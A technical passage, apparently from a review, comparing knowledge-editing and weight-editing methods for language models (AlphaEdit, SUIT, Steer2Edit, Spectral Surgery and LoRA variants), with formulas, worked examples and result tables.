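AlphaEdit also did poorly on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3, where only 45 and 49 per cent of edits succeeded. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan argue that this invalidates the assumptions behind the projection. That seems too strong, because if the matrix's output for a protected key doesn't change, the rescaled output doesn't change either. The rescaling is more likely to interfere with the calculation of what the edit should write.

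### Restricting both the read and the write side

*Knowledge Editing with Subspace-Aware Key-Value Mappings* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) introduces SUIT (Subspace Knowledge Edit), which starts from AlphaEdit's formula but changes the two vectors that go into it.

On the read side, SUIT tries to keep only what distinguishes one subject from another. Park and colleagues collected the keys of 10,000 subjects and computed their SVD. The leading singular vectors describe features that most subjects share. If U holds enough of those vectors to cover a chosen share of the total squared size of the keys (40 per cent in one of their standard settings), the new key is

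k′ = k − UUᵀk.

On the write side, earlier methods search for any vector that makes the new answer likely when added to the residual stream h, with no built-in limit on the vector's size. SUIT looks for only two unit vectors, w₁ for the new answer and w₂ for the old one, and swaps h's components along them. For example, if h·w₁ = 1 and h·w₂ = 5, SUIT adds 4w₁ − 4w₂, which leaves 5 along w₁ and 1 along w₂ when the two directions are at right angles. The added vector can therefore never be much larger than the model's existing signal for the old answer.

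The table gives results after 1,000 edits on CounterFact, a standard set of deliberately false facts. Here an answer counts only if it is the model's top prediction.

| Model | Method | Edits that succeed | Paraphrases that follow | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.3% | 95.0% | 49.0% |
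| GPT-J | SUIT | 98.6% | 93.3% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaEdit | 97.1% | 91.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SUIT | 99.5% | 86.8% | 74.4% |

SUIT keeps many more neighbouring facts, but usually a smaller share of paraphrases follow the edit. On ZsRE, a set of question-answering edits, the drop was larger for Qwen, from 86 to 77 per cent. AlphaEdit looks much worse here than in the reproduction study, even with half as many edits, probably because the stricter scoring counts a neighbouring fact as lost whenever any other answer ranks above the correct one.

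Most of the improvement comes from restricting the key, which is the read side of the edit. On Llama 3, this alone raised the share of neighbouring facts kept from 31.0 to 74.7 per cent, while restricting only what the edit writes raised it to 44.6 per cent. Adding the write restriction to the key restriction did not improve this measure further (74.2 per cent), but it made the edits more reliable and helped them carry over to paraphrases.

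Park and colleagues also measured how much of the change at neighbouring facts came through the features that subjects share. In the first edited layer, the proportion was 0.81 for AlphaEdit, 0.68 for MEMIT and 0.02 for SUIT. AlphaEdit's figure is surprising because its projection should remove common directions. Perhaps many of these directions have eigenvalues just below the cutoff, so AlphaEdit treats them as unused even though most names have a small component along them.

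Park and colleagues' results for Qwen conflict with Anand's. Both applied 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to the same 7-billion-parameter model. Anand's copy fell to chance on MMLU, while Park and colleagues' average over six language benchmarks fell only from 28.9 to 28.1. That average was already low before editing, so it had less room to fall. Anand also used different software and computed the statistics behind the projection from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. A smaller sample could easily miss directions that needed protection, though nobody has checked whether this caused the collapse.

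Editing-anchor compression keeps only the dimensions of each weight update that matter most for the new fact, so the weights drift less over a long sequence of edits.

### Choosing a write direction that later layers ignore

In the emoticon edit, Bushnaq and colleagues made the component write along the unembedding direction of "o". Another direction might do less harm if it still raised the score of "o" but had little effect on what layer 3 reads, though nobody has reported testing this. Avoiding everything that layer 3 reads is almost certainly impossible, but the softer problem of limiting the effect on layer 3 always has a solution.

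Let û be the unembedding direction of "o", scaled to length one, and let the vectors vᵢ be the directions that layer 3 reads. Give each a weight wᵢ for how much harm a change in its activation would do. The problem is then to choose u so as to

minimise Σ wᵢ(vᵢ·u)² + μ‖u‖², subject to û·u = 1.

The constraint fixes the direct push towards "o". The first term penalises disturbance to layer 3, and the second keeps u short. With G = Σ wᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ + μI, the quantity to minimise is uᵀGu, and the solution is

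u* = G⁻¹û/(ûᵀG⁻¹û).

This mirrors ROME's read direction C⁻¹kₑ, which avoids the inputs that other text produces. Output Vector Editing solves a similar problem, but the directions it avoids are the unembedding directions of other tokens.

For example, suppose û = (0.6, 0.8) and G has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so layer 3 is much more sensitive to the first coordinate. Writing û gives a penalty of 3.88. The best direction is about (0.10, 1.18), which gives the same push towards "o" with a penalty of 1.47.

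The weights wᵢ are harder to determine than the vectors vᵢ. A decomposition could supply the vectors and show which parts matter on which texts, but its causal importance scores measure the effect of shrinking a part, not the effect of shifting its input. The formula also approximates layer 3's response as linear, so it suits small edits better than large ones.

Even a perfect choice of u would not change how the component responds to stray inputs. SUIT makes a different kind of edit, so its figures are only a loose guide here, but they suggest that an editor with time for only one improvement should work on the read side first.

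## How component edits compare with low-rank fine-tuning

Replacing or rescaling one component is a rank-one change to its weight matrix, so a rank-1 LoRA on the same matrix could make the same edit. If a single-component edit does better than LoRA, as it did in the German experiment, the advantage must come from how the editor found the edit.

This argument applies only to edits that change one component per matrix. Five of the 16 subcomponents in the first German edit belong to the last layer's attention output matrix, so rescaling them can produce a rank-5 change in that matrix. Neither the rank-1 nor the rank-4 LoRA could have copied the edit exactly. The extra rank can't have mattered much, since the rank-1 LoRA outperformed this edit once trained on enough German text.

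The two methods also share their limits. Whatever the input, a rank-one change to an attention output matrix or an MLP down matrix can directly shift the residual stream only by some multiple of its write direction. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* proves a similar restriction for value and output matrices in a simplified transformer with linear attention. In an ordinary transformer, changes to the value matrix are slightly less restricted. The write direction of a value component in the Goodfire model spans six heads, each with its own attention pattern, so the direct shift can be any mixture of six fixed directions.

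### What each method fits, and what it starts with

| Edit | Numbers fitted | Text used to fit them |
|---|---|---|
| Emoticon, write vector set by rule | 1 (the strength α) | None |
| German, one subcomponent | 1 | As few as 4 German tokens, plus English |
| German, 16 subcomponents | 16 | 2 to 2,048 German tokens, plus English |
| LoRA on one 768 × 3,072 matrix | 3,840 per unit of rank | 10 or 947 emoticon passages |
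| LoRA on all 24 matrices, rank 1 | 55,296 | 2 to 2,048 German tokens, plus English |
| LoRA on all 24 matrices, rank 4 | 221,184 | 2 to 2,048 German tokens, plus English |

The table leaves out most of the fitting behind the component edits. The German subcomponent has a read direction and a write direction of 768 numbers each, which VPD fitted on about 13 billion tokens. Choosing that subcomponent from 9,972 live ones added about 13 bits of information.

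Decomposing the model also takes far more compute than training a LoRA. The network that predicts causal importance has about eight times as many weights as the model and trained on about a quarter as many tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so this network alone took about twice as much compute as the model's original training. By the same estimate, training a LoRA on 947 passages of 41 tokens for a hundred passes takes less than a 25,000th of the importance network's compute. An editor would have to make tens of thousands of edits before the decomposition took less compute than training a LoRA for each one, so the reason to use it has to be that labels are scarce or that the editor needs to know what an edit will do.

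Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing the model only on the data that matters for a particular purpose, which might take much less compute. This could make component edits less useful, because a read direction fitted only on informal text with emoticons would not have been trained to stay inactive on computer code.

In the German experiment only the component edit benefited from the decomposition, but in the emoticon experiment LoRA did too. Its training passages were selected using the decomposition, which had already separated the colons that begin emoticons from other colons. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to label the passages. A simple text search would do much of that labelling for emoticons, but for a behaviour with no fixed wording, labelling could take more work than anything else in the job.

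Neither experiment included the baseline that would best settle the comparison, a LoRA whose KL penalty covers a broad sample of the Pile. The penalty needs no labels because its targets are the original model's predictions, so LoRA could use much of the same unlabelled text as the decomposition with little extra effort. Someone would still have to remove the German or the emoticons from the sample first, or the penalty would penalize the intended change.

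### Why LoRA protects only what its penalty covers

The adapter's training loss has one term for the target behaviour and one for the protected text, so it does not directly penalise changes to the model's behaviour on other text.

Take a rank-one adapter u vᵀ on a single matrix. Let xₜ be the matrix's input at training position t, and let δₜ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output at that position. The gradient with respect to the weights is

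G = Σ δₜxₜᵀ,

and a step of gradient descent changes the read direction v by a multiple of

Gᵀu = Σ (u·δₜ)xₜ.

This is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Plain gradient descent can therefore move v only within the space that those inputs span, and any part of v at right angles to all of them keeps its random starting value. Optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry separately, so they can change that part too, but they have no more information about what it should be.

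Suppose v starts at (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), the target input is (1, 0, 0), and the only protected input is (0, 1, 0). Training might raise the first entry to 2 and cut the second to 0, but it leaves the third at 0.3 because both inputs are zero there. An unrelated input of (0, 0, 4) then has a read activation of 1.2, more than half the target's 2. One protected passage with an input along the third coordinate would have prevented this.

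The emoticon adapters work in a space of 3,072 dimensions, one per neuron. Ten passages of 41 tokens supply at most 410 input vectors, which leaves at least 2,662 dimensions that training never touches. The 947 passages supply up to 38,827 vectors, enough to cover every dimension if they are varied enough. This fits the result that the small training set protected only the text near emoticons, while the large one also protected the rest of the dataset.

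A component edit has the opposite weakness. Its read direction doesn't depend on the training examples, so more examples can't improve it. As a rough model, suppose the component edit always does damage D, while LoRA's damage after n examples is L + c/n. LoRA then overtakes the component edit at

n = c/(D − L).

With the invented values D = 0.010, L = 0.004 and c = 0.3, LoRA's damage is 0.034 at 10 examples, equals the component edit's 0.010 at 50, and falls to 0.0043 at 947. Both Goodfire experiments show this general kind of crossover.

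The model applies only to text that resembles the protected text. Extra German tokens gave LoRA no training signal to preserve French, because the penalty left French out. The single multiplier mostly left French unaffected because its training could not change the read direction. The read direction would have been just as fixed if the subcomponent had been a poor one.

### Steer2Edit: component edits computed from a steering vector

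In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) edit weights without a decomposition or gradient training. They start from steering vectors, which are usually used to push a model's activations towards some behaviour. To get steering vectors for refusal, they collect responses in which the model refuses a harmful request and responses in which it helps with a harmless one. They average the output of each attention block and each MLP separately over each set, and the difference between the two averages is the steering vector s for that block.

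Their method then edits attention heads and individual MLP neurons. Let W be the part of the output or down matrix that belongs to one head or neuron, and let ŝ be s scaled to length one. The edit is

ΔW = λ ŝ k̂ᵀ, with k̂ = Wᵀŝ/‖Wᵀŝ‖.

It writes along ŝ because that is the behaviour to change, and it reads along Wᵀŝ because those are the inputs on which the head or neuron already writes along ŝ. The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between s and the average output of the head or neuron:

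λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

Here ρ sets the overall budget, and α (unrelated to the α of the emoticon edit) sets how many heads and neurons stay unchanged. A head or neuron doesn't change if its |g| is below ρα.

Substituting k̂ into the first formula gives

ΔWx = (λ/‖Wᵀŝ‖) ŝ (ŝᵀWx).

The last factor, ŝᵀWx, is the amount that the head or neuron already writes along ŝ. The edit therefore multiplies that amount by m = 1 + λ/‖Wᵀŝ‖ and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. This rescales one rank-one component of W, with write direction ŝ and read direction Wᵀŝ.

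For example, let ρ = 0.4 and α = 0.5, and suppose ‖Wᵀŝ‖ = 0.5 for each of three heads. A head with g = 0.6 gets λ = 2 and m = 5, so its push towards the behaviour becomes five times as strong. A head with g = 0.1 doesn't change. A head with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5 and m = 0, which removes its contribution along ŝ.

The method needs no gradient descent, but it still requires fitting. Sun and colleagues try 125 combinations of ρ for attention, ρ for MLPs and α, then search a finer grid and rank the results by the target behaviour on held-out data.

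The table gives some of the results, in per cent. "Refusal" is the average refusal rate under two kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. "Truthfulness" is how often the model ranks a true answer above a plausible false one. "Other ability" is the average score on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

| Model | Behaviour | Before | After | Other ability, before | Other ability, after |
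|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Refusal | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Refusal | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Refusal | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Truthfulness | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

The target behaviour changes a great deal in every row, but the side effects range from almost none to a loss of 16 points. The edited Llama 2 7B also refuses more harmless requests that sound risky (66.4 per cent, up from 60.1). When steering raises this rate to about the same level, refusal under jailbreaks reaches only 60.5 per cent, so Steer2Edit is the more selective of the two.

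The sign of the read direction strongly affects the result. To shorten the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues edited only MLP neurons. A neuron passes a single number to its column of the down matrix, so its read direction is either plus or minus. On a mathematics test, the model used 6,675 tokens per problem before any edit, 4,136 with the signs from the formula, and 6,389 with signs from the SVD of each column, which are arbitrary. Sun and colleagues meant the SVD version to test whether a matrix's own dominant direction is good enough, but for single neurons it can only test the sign.

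### Was the LoRA comparison fair?

Sun and colleagues also trained a rank-1 LoRA and a full fine-tune for each behaviour, and they report the results only in plots, without a table of figures. Full fine-tuning raised refusal, but it also made the models refuse harmless requests and sharply reduced their ability, especially in Mistral 7B. It improved truthfulness modestly, again with some side effects, and shortened reasoning about as well as steering did. The rank-1 LoRA had little effect on any of the three behaviours, which they attribute to its limited capacity.

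The LoRA could have represented the entire Steer2Edit solution, so a lack of capacity can't be the explanation. All the heads in a layer share the same ŝ, so their edits add up to ŝ times a single row, which is a rank-one change to the whole attention output matrix. The neuron edits in a layer likewise add up to a rank-one change to the down matrix. The LoRA had a rank-one adapter on each of those matrices and on five others per layer.

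The training data is a more likely cause. Steer2Edit uses both sets of responses, but the fine-tuning used only the set that shows the desired behaviour. For refusal, that set is the model's own refusals of plain harmful requests. If the model refuses nearly all such requests, these responses are an ordinary sample of its output, and the gradient from training a model on its own samples averages to zero. The adapter would then have had almost nothing to learn, whatever its rank.

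As far as Sun and colleagues describe it, the training also had no penalty for changing other behaviour, so nothing in it trained the fully fine-tuned model to keep helping with harmless requests. A LoRA trained to refuse jailbreaks and to match the original model on ordinary requests would be a much stronger baseline. Their result is good evidence that one can compute a useful rank-one edit from averages of activations, but it only weakly supports the claim that LoRA couldn't have found one as good.

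### Rescaling the directions that LoRA has learned

An editor can also treat a trained LoRA as a set of components. The SVD splits the adapter's change into rank-one terms σₖuₖvₖᵀ, and the editor can strengthen or weaken each one. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spectral Surgery* with rank-16 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They kept all the directions and changed only the singular values in the attention output and MLP down matrices, a total of 1,024 numbers for Llama (32 layers × 2 matrices × 16) and 1,152 for Qwen.

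To decide which values to change, they measured how the loss on a small set of examples responds to each one. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapter's weight change, the derivative with respect to σₖ is

gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ.

The derivative with respect to the multiplier in the German experiment has the same form, with the subcomponent's own u and v. Some of Tian and colleagues' rules raise the singular values with large |gₖ| and lower those with small |gₖ|. Another rule takes the sign of gₖ into account. It rescales gₖ, then replaces σₖ with σₖe^(−gₖ). If σₖ = 2, a rescaled gradient of 0.5 lowers it to 1.21, and one of −0.5 raises it to 3.30.

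They report gains of up to 4.4 points on common-sense questions and 2.4 points on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. The HumanEval gain amounts to four more problems solved. They conclude that a few directions in an adapter provide most of its benefit, while many of the others are neutral or harmful.

Tian and colleagues found that rescaling the singular values at random sometimes also beat the original adapter, so an improvement doesn't show that the method picked out the harmful directions. The gradients are also hard to interpret after training. At a true minimum of the training loss every gₖ is zero, because training could have changed σₖ itself. Any nonzero gradient must therefore come from incomplete training, noise, or differences between the calibration examples and the training data.

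If the finding holds, removing the directions that do nothing for the task should reduce off-target damage without hurting task performance, because each one still changes the output for every input that overlaps with its read direction. Tian and colleagues didn't test this, since they evaluated each adapter only on the ability it was trained for.

They also found that an adapter's write directions are much more similar across layers than expected by chance. When many layers write in the same direction, their off-target effects can add up instead of partly cancelling, which makes the damage grow faster under the square law. The effects add up only if the read activations have the same sign.

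Earlier comparisons of LoRA with full fine-tuning, which Tian and colleagues mention, describe "intruder" directions, which are prominent singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the original ones. To see how they arise, suppose W is a 2×2 matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its singular vectors lie along the two axes. Adding a rank-one change of size 10 whose input and output directions are both (0.71, 0.71) turns the leading singular vector from (1, 0) to about (0.77, 0.63). In thousands of dimensions, a vector like this can be nearly perpendicular to every original one.

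Component edits can also produce intruders. A learned subcomponent is generally not a singular vector of its matrix, so amplifying it strongly pulls the leading directions towards it, and replacing its write direction can introduce a new one. Finding an intruder therefore doesn't show that LoRA is less precise than component editing. The damage depends on which inputs activate the new direction, and a benchmark may not detect it. In Anand's tests, a gently tuned LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged while perplexity nearly tripled.

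### A LoRA restricted to chosen directions

A decomposition could help show what a LoRA has learned. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest projecting the gradient from each training step onto the subcomponents, to see which ones the step strengthens, weakens or alters. They also suggest decomposing the total weight change after fine-tuning. The projection would probably leave much unexplained. The MLP down matrix has 3,584 subcomponents but about 2.36 million weights, so the subcomponents span at most 0.15 per cent of the dimensions in which the matrix can change.

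Their proposed hybrid uses the decomposition during training instead, by letting LoRA choose only among the read or write directions of selected subcomponents. One general way to set this up is to pick write directions uᵢ and read directions vⱼ from the same matrix and to train only the numbers Mᵢⱼ in

ΔW = Σ Mᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ.

Each diagonal entry of M rescales one subcomponent, and each off-diagonal entry connects one subcomponent's read direction to another's write direction. For the six emoticon subcomponents, M has 36 entries, or 42 if the editor adds the unembedding direction of "o" as a seventh write direction. An unrestricted rank-6 LoRA on the same matrix has 23,040 parameters.

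The restriction guarantees that an input orthogonal to all six read directions gets exactly the same output from the edited matrix as before, even if training goes badly or the penalty leaves something out. Ordinary LoRA has no such guarantee. The guarantee is less useful when the read directions are less selective. If all six respond weakly to colons in code, for example, no choice of M can remove those responses unless they happen to cancel.

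A more ambitious version, which came out of the German experiment, would also allow new connections between layers. Let w be the unit-length read direction of a component in layer 3. Adding c w vᵀ to the layer 2 down matrix raises that component's activation by c(v·x), ignoring later rescaling of the residual stream. The editor would choose which components to connect, and training would set one number per connection. The model could then learn something new, but only through the connections the editor had chosen.

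Bushnaq and colleagues describe the hybrid as future work and report no test of it. The German experiment covers only the diagonal case, in which training rescales subcomponents without connecting them to each other.
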